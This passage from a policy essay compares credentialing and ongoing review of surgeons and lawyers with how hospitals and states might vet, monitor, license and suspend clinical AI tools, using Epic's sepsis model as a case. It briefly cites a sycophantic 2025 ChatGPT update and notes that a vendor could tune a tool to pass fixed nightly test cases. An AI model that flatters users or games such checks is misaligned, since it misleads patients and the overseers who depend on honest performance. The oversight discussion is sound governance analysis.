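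Next she requests privileges for named procedures. The hospital might allow her to remove part of the bowel by open or keyhole surgery, but not with a surgical robot, which she has used only three times. Several people have to agree. In Loma Linda University's *Credentialing & Privileging for Conversations on Leadership*, a renewal request goes from the head of the service to a credentials committee, then to the medical executive committee, the chief executive and the board of trustees.

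A doctor's close review begins on the day she gets her privileges. The Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, guidance from the main accreditor of US hospitals, requires this review for every new privilege, whatever the doctor's certificates, experience or reputation. The hospital must decide beforehand what it will measure, how and for how long, and when it needs an outside reviewer. For a surgeon, an experienced colleague (a proctor) often watches her first few operations.

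She is also subject to the ongoing review that covers everyone. The Joint Commission's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)* requires the hospital to review data on her work at least every 12 months, and most hospitals do so every six, according to Loma Linda University. The data can include infection rates, length of stay, complaints and comments from nurses. When the data concern the quality of her care, the reviewer should be about as well qualified as she is.

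If too many of a surgeon's patients need a second operation, the hospital can put her back under close review, restrict her privileges or suspend them. It must also have a procedure for a fair hearing and an appeal, as the Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025) explains. If it restricts her privileges for more than 30 days because of concerns about her competence, it has to report the restriction to the National Practitioner Data Bank, where her next employer will find it. These rules protect her from a hasty decision, but they probably make committees slow to act.

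### Few cases and weak indicators

Most surgeons do too few operations of any one kind for their complication rates to reliably show how skilled they are. Suppose 5% of an ordinary surgeon's patients have a serious complication after a certain operation, and 10% of a poor surgeon's patients do. Each surgeon does 20 of these operations a year, and the hospital starts a close review after three complications. The poor surgeon has about a 32% chance of reaching three in a year, and an ordinary surgeon about 8%. If one surgeon in 20 is poor, more than four in five of those who trigger a review will be ordinary surgeons who reached three complications by chance.

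When a surgeon performs few procedures at a hospital, the Joint Commission lets that hospital add data from another hospital where the surgeon holds the same privileges, but it must still collect its own data.

Many hospitals also choose poor indicators. *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026) reports that, of the ten medical staff requirements hospitals most often failed in the accreditor's 2025 inspections, three concerned OPPE and two concerned FPPE. Some hospitals judged every specialty by the same measures, such as completed records, length of stay and readmissions. A radiologist who regularly missed tumours could do well on all of them. Other hospitals relied on a department head's impression, or had no data at all when they renewed someone's privileges.

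Inspectors also found doctors doing procedures for which they held no privileges, and whole groups of contracted radiologists whom the hospital had never credentialed. These findings are evidence that hospitals often fail to carry out the reviews, but inspections cannot show how often a properly run review catches a poor surgeon.

### The same steps for an AI tool

Suppose a hospital wants to use a language model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell patients and their family doctors what happened in hospital and which drugs the patient should now take. It could adapt the process as follows, using invented numbers.

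| Step | Surgeon | Discharge-summary tool |
|---|---|---|
| Credentialing | Licence, training, references, data bank | The developer's test results and the patients they cover, known faults, the model's version, experience at other hospitals |
| Privileging | Named procedures | Drafting summaries for adults on the cardiology ward, with a doctor signing each one |
| FPPE | A proctor watches the first operations | Four weeks of drafts that the ward never sees, then 200 live drafts with a pharmacist checking every drug list |
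| OPPE | Complications, complaints, review of notes | Drug errors in a monthly sample, doctors' edits, calls from family doctors, readmissions |
| Return to close review | A cluster of complications | Drug errors in over 2% of the sample, one serious injury, or a change to the tool |
| Suspension | Committee decision, hearing, appeal | A named committee, or its deputy on call, switches the tool off |

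An AI system's credentials are weaker than a surgeon's because the developer writes most of them and profits from selling the system. A surgeon's medical school does not earn a fee when a hospital hires her.

The privilege should be narrow, because evidence about one use may not apply to another. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease. US regulators approved it for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with the eye disease. The evidence for that use would not support using it to find other eye conditions.

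McCradden and colleagues also argue that hospitals should evaluate a tool together with the people and procedures around it. They cite research on Sepsis Watch, a warning system that depended heavily on nurses who got medical teams to respond to its output. A hospital that copied the software without the nurses would be using an untested system. The written permission should therefore cover who acts on the output as well as what the software does.

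Running a tool silently, as Penda did for half its officers in Nairobi, shows how accurate it is but not whether doctors will read the drafts before signing them, so the hospital also needs a proctored stage. Duke University's health system separates the two stages. Armando Bedoya and colleagues (2022) describe a programme that takes each predictive model through development, silent evaluation, a test of its effectiveness in practice, and general use. Duke was managing 52 models this way at the time. At Stanford, Alison Callahan and colleagues (2024) reported a more selective process that also estimates usefulness and cost before a tool goes live. Two of its first six candidates had moved on to planning and implementation. Both sets of figures count tools that went through review, so they provide little evidence of whether patients did better.

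Monitoring a tool in live use is hard because doctors' responses to its alarms can change patients' outcomes. If an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis. The record then shows a false alarm, even though the tool worked as intended. Data from the silent period do not have this problem, so the hospital should keep them for comparison.

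Suspending an AI model ought to be easier than suspending a surgeon. Software has no livelihood to lose, so a committee can switch it off first and investigate afterwards. A licensing proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues, summarised by Penn LDI, would let a hospital's AI committee deactivate any model that fell below set thresholds. The contract should let the hospital do this without the vendor's consent, and ward staff have to remain able to write summaries themselves.

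### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

Hospitals would have benefited from applying the ban on exemptions for reputation to an AI tool from Epic, the medical records company. The tool estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

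Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They got 0.63. At the alert threshold that Michigan used, which was within Epic's recommended range, the results for every 1,000 stays came to roughly this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave an alert | 22 | 159 |
| Model gave no alert | 44 | 775 |

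Doctors would have had to look into about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis, and the model still missed two-thirds of the patients who had it. Only about five of the 22 patients it caught had not already received antibiotics in time, so doctors would have learned little from the other 17 alerts.

Some of the gap may exist because Epic's developers used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, while Wong's team used clinical criteria. Epic objected that a hospital has to tune the model before using it. If so, hospitals still needed to check the model locally, even if it had scored well elsewhere. Epic later revised the model, so the 2021 figures don't measure the current version's performance.

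Michigan had already had a different problem with the same model. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the hospital's AI committee switched the model off in April 2020 because it was giving spurious alerts. The likely cause was Covid-19, which had filled the wards with feverish patients who did not have bacterial sepsis. Ongoing review also has to catch this kind of drift, in which a change in patients makes a model less accurate, and Michigan's committee caught it and had the power to act.

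### The Joint Commission's guidance and certificate

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, companies and patient organisations, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, a guide to managing AI in hospitals. The process it describes has much in common with the one for surgeons. It recommends a governance group with a named person in charge, questions to vendors about testing and bias, checks on local data, and monitoring that is more frequent for tools that influence clinical decisions. It also recommends that hospitals report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent body, so that others can learn from them.

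The guidance is looser than the rules for surgeons. It sets no maximum interval between reviews and does not require a proctored period for every new tool. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) points out that hospitals can get the accreditation they need to bill insurers without following the guidance, but predicts that the guidance will matter in court. An injured patient's lawyer could cite it as a standard of reasonable care, and a doctor could cite it to argue that checking the tool was the hospital's job.

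CHAI followed the guidance with more detailed playbooks in 2026, after consulting more than 100 healthcare organisations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A week later the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate that covers a hospital's governance, data management, monitoring, training and efforts to reduce bias. The certificate does not validate individual AI products, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*.

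Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital network in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. Its announcement lists the areas that the inspectors reviewed, but not how many tools the network uses, how many it has rejected or how accurate they are. For a patient, this is a bit like learning that a hospital has a good credentials committee, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether a particular surgeon is competent.

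### When an update changes the candidate

A surgeon is still the same person after she passes her close review, but a vendor can replace the model behind a tool overnight without changing the tool's name or appearance.

The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that vendors tell hospitals about updates that "might require an unplanned performance check", but do not list those updates. A hospital could start with rules like these.

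| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Silent running again, then proctored use |
| New instructions, alert threshold or reference documents | Rerun a fixed set of past cases, and proctor live use if the results shift |
| New source of data, such as another laboratory | Silent running on patients whose records include it |
| New ward, type of patient or task | A new privilege |
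| Fewer staff to check the output | Proctored use again, although the software is the same |
| New screen layout or faster response | Watch for a few weeks whether doctors edit the drafts less or more |

The last row may look fussy, but in Nairobi the speed of AI Consult affected whether clinical officers used its advice at all.

Comparing averages is a poor way to check an update. Suppose the old version of the discharge tool got the drug list right in 920 of 1,000 past cases and the new one gets 930 right. The new version might have fixed 40 old errors and introduced 30 new ones. If b is the number of cases that got better, w the number that got worse and n the total, the standard error of the difference is approximately

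√(b + w) / n

Here it is about 0.8 percentage points, so the one-point improvement could easily be due to chance. The 30 new errors deserve more attention than the average. If most of them concern patients on dialysis, the hospital should not use the tool for those patients, even if the new version is better for everyone else.

Returning to close review after every small change would be expensive and would encourage hospitals to keep old versions with known faults. For software that counts as a medical device, the FDA lets developers agree with it in advance on changes they may make without a new application. A hospital and its vendor could list similar changes in their contract. But Palmieri and colleagues note that the FDA has concentrated on automated AI that involves no physician, so hospitals cannot assume that it has checked an update to a drafting tool.

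### Changes the hospital cannot see

All these rules depend on the hospital knowing that something has changed. A company may sell a tool that runs on another company's model and includes parts from subcontractors and open-source projects. Healthcare organisations often cannot see all the AI components in such products, according to the *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) from HSCC, an American health industry council. Like the contracted radiologists whom nobody had credentialed, some AI features enter use without review. Digital Health Insights describes features switching on inside products that hospitals already have under contract, so the committee that vets new tools never sees them.

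*Healthcare AI Supply Chains Need Lifecycle Risk Control* recommends contract clauses on updates, returning to an earlier version, and disclosing third-party models. A hospital could also insist that the vendor not replace the current version until the hospital has tested the next one. This only works if the vendor controls the underlying model or has its own agreement with the company that does.

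The hospital can also look for changes itself. It could run the same 200 invented cases through the tool every night and investigate when the answers differ more than usual. It would first need several weeks of results to learn how much the answers vary by chance. Counting alerts or edits each day takes even less work, though a sudden jump may come from a change in the patients rather than the tool, as it did at Michigan.

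Neither check would catch everything. The 200 cases may not include the kind of patient that the update affects, and a vendor who noticed the same cases arriving every night could make sure the tool handled them well. Still, both checks work much faster than a surgeon's annual review. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic 2025 update to ChatGPT three days after releasing it. A hospital that looked at its data once a year would probably have missed such a brief fault.

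### Who does the reviewing

All this takes staff time. If a clinician spends ten minutes checking each of 100 outputs a month, reviewing one tool takes about 17 hours a month. Reviewing thirty tools would take 500 hours, or roughly three full-time clinicians, not counting time spent investigating problems.

Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues doubt that many of them could carry out an independent audit. They cite a survey in which 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked it for bias. Smaller clinics have the same difficulty. CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, mentions their small compliance teams and weak bargaining power with vendors. A small centre may therefore be unable to get contract terms that require vendors to tell it about updates.

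The vendor could do the monitoring instead, and the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance allows vendors to supply some of it. Vendors have the engineers and can see results from many hospitals. But they also have a product to sell, so a hospital should at least choose the sample of cases and keep the raw results.

Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat the work. Hospitals don't examine every doctor's competence from scratch, because they can rely on a state licence. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to test AI for everyone. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics worry that CHAI could favour the dominant vendors because so many of its members are from industry.

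Hospitals already share some of this work for doctors who treat patients by video. Federal rules let a small hospital rely on the credentialing and privileging decisions of the larger hospital where the doctor is based, if the two have a written agreement. The small hospital must then report complaints and harm to patients to the larger hospital. A similar arrangement for AI could let a rural hospital use a university hospital's silent-running results and its tests of each update.

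The sepsis model's results at Michigan suggest that the rural hospital would still need some evidence of its own. It could start with a short silent run and ask the larger hospital to read a sample of the results. If it can't do that, it can treat the tool like an operation that nobody on its staff can proctor, and either bring in an outside reviewer or not offer it. That is harder when the tool comes already switched on in the records software.

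## Proposals to license clinical AI

Doctors need a state licence before a hospital will consider them for privileges. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) proposed that AI systems should need one too. By late 2026, other researchers had worked out some of the proposal's details, and a think tank had written a rival version as a model law for states.

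### The argument from device regulation

The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices. According to Bressman and colleagues, this process works well for a tool from one manufacturer with one narrow task, such as classifying suspicious spots on a lung scan. The FDA can check how often the tool classifies the spots correctly and clear it for that task.

A generative model can discuss a rash, a blood test and a drug dose in one conversation. One company may have built the underlying model, another adapted it and a third added a plug-in, so it is unclear which of them is responsible to the regulator. The model may also change after approval. Licensing already covers people who do many different things and keep learning, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who work under varying degrees of supervision. The proposal also compares Americans' current worries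 about chatbots that invent facts with their worries in the late nineteenth century about quack remedies and badly trained doctors.

David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel had similarly suggested in *NEJM AI* in 2024 that regulators might do better to treat generative AI as a new kind of clinician than as a new kind of device.

The complaint about device regulation seems right, but licensing may not solve the problem. An American medical licence is so broad that a dermatologist may legally deliver a baby. States can grant such broad licences because every doctor has had the same general training and because hospitals later narrow what each doctor may do. The AI licence would instead list each function the system may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. A licensing board would need evidence for every item on that list, just as the FDA needs evidence for every intended use, so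 the licence could amount to a set of device approvals.

Licensing would mostly add oversight after approval, through a supervised start, yearly retesting and a body that hears complaints. These are worth having, though Congress could also direct the FDA to provide them.

### Exams and an AI "residency"

Under the proposal, a system would first take "AI national board examinations" in each competency it claims. It would then work under supervision in accredited health systems, a stage Bressman and colleagues compare to a residency. If it did well, it would get a licence for a defined scope. Each year it would retake updated tests, and a licensing board would review how it had performed in patient care. Ideally, this would be a new federal board. The FDA could keep its role in assessing systems before release, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could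 handle discipline.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a pass mark for clinical AI in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty exams.

That is stricter than the rule for people, since most of those who score below the median still become doctors. But it would probably exclude few current models. The exam no longer includes actors, and Bean's experiment showed that a model can do well on exam-style questions while the people using it do badly. An exam in which untrained people play the patients would screen models better.

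The supervised period could make up for a weak exam, but only for patients like the ones the system saw. Bergman's example is a health centre in a rural area that has lost most or all of its doctors. A university hospital would have plenty of experts to supervise the system's residency, but its patients would differ from those at the rural centre, where hardly anyone is available to supervise. Doctors elsewhere could read the transcripts, as Utah's reviewers do, though they would not see the patient either.

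Bergman would tie the licence to the setting and also require hospitals to test the system on their own patients. This is the safe choice, but it makes the scheme expensive. A developer that wants to serve 1,000 rural clinics would need either 1,000 supervised periods or a ruling on which clinics are alike, and nobody has yet worked out how to decide that.

The stage called "residency" is also closer to a probationary period, because the system learns nothing from its supervisors unless its developer revises it.

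Bergman accepts these difficulties because of the shortage of doctors. AI that helps existing clinicians work faster is still limited by their number, so he argues that only systems that work with little or no supervision can add capacity. But the licence in his own example lets the system take histories and recommend next steps, and does not let it prescribe without a clinician. The system might deal immediately with patients who need no prescription, but the others would still need a clinician, which the area lacks.

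### The Cicero Institute's bills

The Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, published *The AI Medical Services Act* in January 2026 and a revised version, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, in August. Both are templates that a state legislature could adopt.

Bressman's scheme would license the base model, according to Trang's *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* (2025). Cicero would license the company that runs the service, which at least settles who is answerable when several firms have contributed parts. Its class A licence covers services that the state regulates as medical practice and that do not rely on FDA clearance. Class B is for systems the FDA has cleared, and class C is for therapy, coaching or monitoring without diagnosis.

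Each licence also carries an autonomy level:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Work that needs no licence, but the company wants one, for instance to bill insurers |
| L1 | Advises on critical or urgent conditions |
| L2 | Diagnoses or treats under a clinician who can step in |
| L3 | Diagnoses or treats with no clinician involved in each case |

Systems at L2 and L3 may prescribe anything within their scope except controlled substances. Systems that only advise on chronic or non-critical conditions need no licence, even if they advise patients directly. This exemption is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a patient who asks about a headache does not know whether it comes from tension or a bleed on the brain. The bills classify a condition by what is reasonably knowable at the time. This protects the company from being judged in hindsight, but it does not settle in advance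 whether the company needs a licence.

The state has 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if the plan needs a full ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company can swear that it meets the safety and insurance requirements and receive a provisional licence for up to 90 days. If the licensing office is understaffed, a system could therefore reach patients before the state has decided on its application.

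The board needs a two-thirds vote to pass any general rule that materially restricts what licensed systems may do, and it must find in writing that no milder measure would deal with the risk. Cicero wants to stop doctors from using the board to protect their incomes, which is a reasonable concern about professional boards. But in both versions four members can block such a rule, and exactly four seats are reserved for experts in fields such as health technology, AI and patient safety. Loosening a rule doesn't require a two-thirds vote. It seems unwise to make rules harder to tighten than to relax for a technology whose faults often appear only after release. The state could still suspend an individual company without the two-thirds vote.

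The August version changed several other things.

| | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An independent board of 11 | The director of the state's licensing division, advised by a board of nine |
| When a system must meet the performance benchmarks | To get L3, or to leave the provisional period | To get any licence, to leave the provisional period or to widen its scope |
| Provisional period | Up to two years | At least two years, unless the director agrees to shorten it |
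| Records of each version | The model's weights, decision logic and instructions, kept for two years | The same, except for parts the company cannot access, such as another firm's language model |

The exception for records could matter more than the stricter benchmarks. The records exist so that an investigator can replay a decision that harmed someone. Many clinical chatbots run on another firm's language model, and an investigator cannot replay a decision with only the chatbot's instructions.

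During the provisional period the state may confine a system to certain counties or cap its number of patients. A doctor's referral and the patient's consent override those limits if, for example, the patient lives in an area short of clinicians or has several chronic illnesses. The limits are therefore weakest for some of the patients most likely to be harmed, who may also have the most to gain.

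The federal Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a much simpler proposal, would let AI systems prescribe without human sign-off if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared the system. The bill sets up no exam, supervised period or disciplinary body, so the safeguards would depend on the FDA and the states. Bressman and colleagues mention the bill and comment that independent practice "may still be a stretch".

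### What legislatures and doctors did in 2026

Cicero's lobbying arm presented the January bill to an Idaho committee on 27 March. Members asked about human oversight, hacking and the technology experts on the board, then shelved the bill by voice vote, according to the Idaho House Business Committee's *Minutes* (2026). In *House Bill 945*, a review for the free-market Idaho Freedom Foundation, Miller (2026) also marked the bill down for creating a new government board.

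The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) follows the January text closely. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reported that lawmakers advanced it in March, when Cicero's lobbyist was the only person to speak for it. A group of independent physicians objected that new systems need a trained human as a safety check. BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) still listed the bill as in committee in late May, after the session had ended.

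The idea may well return in 2027. ALEC, an organisation that circulates conservative model laws among state legislators, posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* for its members to vote on. The text is nearly identical to the August bill. Utah has gone furthest in practice, but its agreements waive rules for one company at a time and do not create a licence. Texas took the opposite approach in 2025 with a law that, according to the AMA's *State legislative update*, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they tell the patient and stay within the scope of their own licence.

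The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, favours something like the Texas approach. At its annual meeting in June 2026, it adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool, and its leaders said AI should not make decisions autonomously. Its delegates also voted to seek laws requiring AI tools to work "at the direction of the treating physician", according to a press report reposted in Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). The same resolution required the AMA to study the licensing of autonomous AI. AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted by some of its members, proposed model legislation to prevent independent licences for AI "providers".

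Doctors have an obvious financial interest in this position, but that doesn't make their safety argument wrong. Companies that want to sell AI care also have a financial interest.

### Who loses when a model is suspended

Medical boards can fine a doctor, make her retrain or take away her licence. Bressman and colleagues propose giving a digital board similar powers over AI. The board could put a system on probation, require a patch or extra safeguards, or withdraw the system's licence. It would also publish a list of disciplined models.

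Suspending a license would stop a dangerous AI system at least as well as it stops a dangerous doctor, because one order could cover every clinic that uses the system. But the threat of suspension also makes doctors careful beforehand, because malpractice insurance will not replace a lost livelihood. With an AI system, that threat can only influence the people who build and run it.

How well the threat of losing a license deters developers depends on the company. A start-up that sells nothing else could go bankrupt, while a large technology firm might lose only a small product. Unlike a doctor, a firm could also retire the disciplined model and apply again with a slightly different one under a new name, unless the board traced which models were derived from which.

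Patients would also bear part of the loss. When a board suspends one doctor, her colleagues can usually take over her patients. If it suspended an AI system that was the only "doctor" at Bergman's rural health centre and was also used at hundreds of other centres, there might be nobody to take over. A board that knew this might hesitate to act. Cicero would require each company to have a plan for closing down, including transfer of patients' records within 72 hours, but patients would still need someone else to treat them.

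Bressman and colleagues rely partly on liability to keep developers careful. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for a system's mistakes while it had a restricted licence or performed higher-risk functions. As the system gained autonomy, first in lower-risk work, liability would pass to the developer. The advantage is that the party paying for mistakes could then also fix the model.

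Under supervision, however, the clinician would be liable for the faults of a system she cannot change. The experiment with drafted patient messages found that she may also miss those faults. A developer might prefer a restricted licence, because a nominal supervisor would be liable while the system did nearly all the work. Dividing liability from the start according to who could have prevented the error would reduce that incentive, although courts would have to decide each party's share.

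Liability also has to be large enough to matter. Cicero gives $3 million a year as an example of a company's total malpractice cover, a figure it takes from human specialists. For a doctor with 2,000 patients that is $1,500 per patient, but for a service with 100,000 it is $30. The August version directs the state to consider the number of encounters, which is an improvement. Both versions cap damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, except in cases such as gross negligence. The cap would most reduce compensation for people with little income to lose, such as pensioners.

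In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published with Bressman's article, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and list liability among the details it leaves unresolved. They also think a central regulator will still have to check a model for its particular dangers before release, and they are unsure whether licensing boards can acquire the expertise to judge AI.

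The board would need engineers as well as doctors as soon as the first complaint arrived. To find out how often a chatbot would repeat a mistake, the board would have to rerun the case on the version that the patient used, and it would need a legal right to access that version.

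## Supervised practice and portfolios for lawyers

In most American states, a law graduate who passes the written bar exam and a character check may represent clients alone, even if nobody has ever watched her interview one. To fill this gap, some law schools and licensing bodies have borrowed the standardised patient from medicine and started to read the work candidates do for real clients.

### Standardised clients in Glasgow

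Students at the Glasgow Graduate School of Law had to pass a filmed client interview as part of qualifying as lawyers. Other students played the clients, and tutors, who were experienced lawyers teaching there part-time, marked the videos. In *Valuing What Clients Think*, Barton, Cunningham and colleagues (2006) tested whether trained members of the public could both play the client and mark the interview.

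In a pilot in January 2005, the student playing the client, the student playing the lawyer and a tutor each answered 13 matching questions about the same interview. The questions included whether the client felt comfortable, understood the lawyer and would choose the same lawyer again. Neither the students playing lawyers nor the tutors predicted the clients' answers better than chance. The three groups seemed to have similar ideas of what makes a good interview, but they disagreed about whether a particular interview was good.

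Using students as clients may have been part of the problem. The team also had forms from 61 interviews with real clients at law school clinics, where the lawyers' predictions correlated with the clients' answers on 11 of the 13 questions. The correlations were modest, between about 0.25 and 0.55. When asked whether they would want the same lawyer again, 46 of the 61 clients gave the top mark, and the researchers suspected that lawyers and clients agreed partly because both were generally pleased. The lawyers could not reliably tell whether they had said things the client did not understand, or whether they had grasped what mattered most to the client.

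The team then recruited standardised clients, mostly retired people, and Dundee Medical School helped train them to play a part consistently. In a trial, seven trainee solicitors each interviewed two of these clients, three days apart. The clients scored the trainees on whether they would want the same lawyer again, and the trainee with the highest score on the first day got one of the two lowest on the second. The second day's cases were harder and only seven trainees took part, but the result is consistent with case specificity.

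Barton and colleagues also cut the marking form down to what a non-lawyer could judge. The clients rated eight things, such as whether the lawyer listened, summarised their story accurately and spoke in a way they could understand. They recorded on a separate checklist whether the student had asked for particular facts. Law teachers had chosen the facts, so the clients did not need to know why they mattered.

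In January 2006, more than 250 students took the graded interview with standardised clients, and the team compared the clients' marks with the marks tutors gave after watching the videos. It concluded that the clients' marks were valid and reliable enough for a high-stakes exam and that the method was more cost-effective than using tutors. The school adopted the method. The result supports the scoring of an interview, but one 25-minute interview is limited evidence of how a student would handle a different client. The researchers did not claim that lay people could assess every aspect of interviewing. They also warned that standardised clients gradually learn legal vocabulary and then stop noticing language that would confuse a real client.

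Experience does not necessarily make a lawyer better in the client's eyes. Paul Maharg, one of the Glasgow researchers, describes a study of client interviews in slides posted by the American Bar Foundation (2023). Experienced solicitors used less legal jargon than trainees and rated their own interviews higher, but clients saw no difference between the two groups. The clients may have missed real improvements, or experience may have improved the solicitors' confidence more than their interviewing. Either way, a senior lawyer's opinion of a trainee's interview is not a substitute for the client's.

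### The Daniel Webster scholars

New Hampshire was the first state to build standardised clients into a route to a licence. Students in the Daniel Webster Scholar Honors Program, at the University of New Hampshire's law school, spend their last two years on a set programme of practical courses. They interview standardised clients and compile portfolios, which bar examiners review. Those who complete the programme can join the state bar without taking the usual exam, but must still pass an ethics exam and a character check.

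Alli Gerkman and Elena Harman evaluated the programme in *Ahead of the Curve* (2015), written for a legal research institute at the University of Denver. They had scholars and recently admitted lawyers interview standardised clients, and the scholars scored higher. Neither class rank nor law school admission test scores significantly predicted who did well.

This is encouraging, but the scholars had applied for a selective programme and practised with standardised clients in it, while the lawyers may never have met one. As with AMIE's simulated consultations, some of the advantage could come from rehearsing for this kind of test. A comparison of how the two groups' real clients fared would be more convincing.

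The same institute published *Building a Better Bar* (2020), in which Deborah Jones Merritt and Logan Cornett used 50 focus groups of new lawyers and supervisors to find out what beginners need. Many of the new lawyers had taken on clients in their first year, some with little supervision. Merritt and Cornett identified 12 components of minimum competence, including legal research and spotting legal issues, which written exams can test at least in part, but also dealing with clients, managing a workload and seeing the whole of a client's problem. Focus groups can show what new lawyers do and find difficult, but not which weaknesses harm clients most.

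### Oregon's portfolio examination

Oregon combined supervised work with outside grading. According to The Mossy Log's *Law school faculty establish new licensing procedure* (2023), a task force looked at New Hampshire's programme, Canada's supervised practice system and Wisconsin, which admits graduates of its own law schools without an exam. Oregon's Supreme Court approved the Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination in November 2023, and it opened to May 2024 graduates.

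A candidate must first find a job with a lawyer who will supervise her. Under the rules in the Oregon State Bar's *The Oregon Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination*, the employer must normally offer at least 20 paid hours a week, at the salary it gives other recent graduates. The supervisor must have belonged to the state bar for at least two years, must not be a close relative and must normally have no record of public discipline. If the candidate passes the character check, she gets a provisional licence, which is valid only while she has an approved supervisor.

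She then does ordinary legal work and collects evidence of it.

| Requirement | What the candidate does | What the bar checks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised work | At least 675 hours, including time spent on the portfolio | Timesheets signed by the supervisor |
| Writing | Eight pieces, three of at least 1,500 words, each covering a new legal issue | The redacted document, any text she borrowed, and her cover sheet |
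| Client meetings | Leads two interviews or advice sessions | The supervisor's rating form and her cover sheet |
| Negotiations | Leads two, in person, by telephone or in writing | The same, plus the emails if the negotiation was a simulation |
| Ethics | Scores 85 on a national ethics exam, or writes ten journal entries on ethical problems | The score or the entries |

She also has to attend 15 hours of classes on legal practice and spend 10 hours on activities related to diversity or access to justice.

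Each piece of writing has a cover sheet giving its purpose, how the candidate did the research and who helped. Her supervisor attests that the legal analysis is accurate and that enough of the work is the candidate's own for the examiners to judge her by it. She may start from a template or an AI draft, but she must submit that text too and highlight what she changed. Only her own words count towards the minimum length. The Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Handbook for Provisional Licensees* (2026) adds that graders regard borrowing as efficient lawyering, and are sometimes wary of a routine document said to have no source.

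After 350 hours, the candidate must submit a "halfway" portfolio with at least three pieces of work, so that she gets some feedback before the end. The bar holds grading sessions at least four times a year. Under the Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Regulations for Portfolio Submission and Grading* (2025), the examiners first mark sample documents together to align their standards. Two of them then grade each piece of writing if reasonably possible. The examiners do not know whose work they are grading.

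Each piece is either "qualified", meaning it shows minimum competence, or "not qualified". The candidate needs a "qualified" mark on all eight writings, both client meetings and both negotiations. She replaces a failed piece with a new one, not a corrected version, and can do this as often as necessary.

If a candidate can replace failed pieces of writing without limit, passing shows that she can produce eight competent documents, but not that she usually does. Suppose each piece has the same probability p of passing. She will need 8/p pieces on average to collect eight passes, which is 16 pieces if p is 0.5, and the failures disappear from her record once she replaces them.

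If a stricter rule required candidates to pass all eight at the first attempt, someone whose work passed 95% of the time would have about a one in three chance of failing. Oregon's approach also makes sense for people because they learn from each rejection. It would be much less suitable for an AI system, which could produce another memo within seconds. An evaluator would need to count the system's failures as well as its passes.

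### Finished documents and observed meetings

A portfolio of writing and an observed meeting provide different evidence. The candidate chooses which documents to submit, and colleagues may have suggested improvements to them. Oregon allows such help because lawyers often work together, and relies on the cover sheet and the supervisor's attestation to keep it within limits. A good letter to a tenant shows that the candidate, with whatever help she had, applied the law correctly to the facts in the file, but not whether she asked the tenant the right questions or failed to learn an important fact.

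Someone who watches the interview can see this, and can also see what the candidate does when the tenant starts crying or asks a question she can't answer. But the supervisor is normally the only observer. The examiners never see a recording or transcript of a real client meeting. They read the supervisor's ratings and the candidate's own account, and decide whether they would let her conduct such a meeting unsupervised.

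Oregon took this question from medicine's work on entrustment. A medical supervisor who answers it has usually watched the trainee, but the Oregon examiner has to rely on someone else's description. Examiners therefore grade client meetings much less independently than they grade writing, although they do not know who the candidate is in either case.

A standardised client could supply some of the missing evidence. If every candidate interviewed the same client, as in Glasgow, the bar could compare candidates directly and get a rating from someone outside the firm. Oregon already arranges simulated meetings with volunteer clients for candidates whose jobs involve no client contact.

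### Uneven supervisors and scarce placements

Supervisors differ in how much they know, how strictly they mark and how much time they have. Oregon requires them to watch training videos and use the bar's rating forms. It also has several examiners assess each candidate's work over time, so one lenient supervisor cannot get a candidate through on weak writing.

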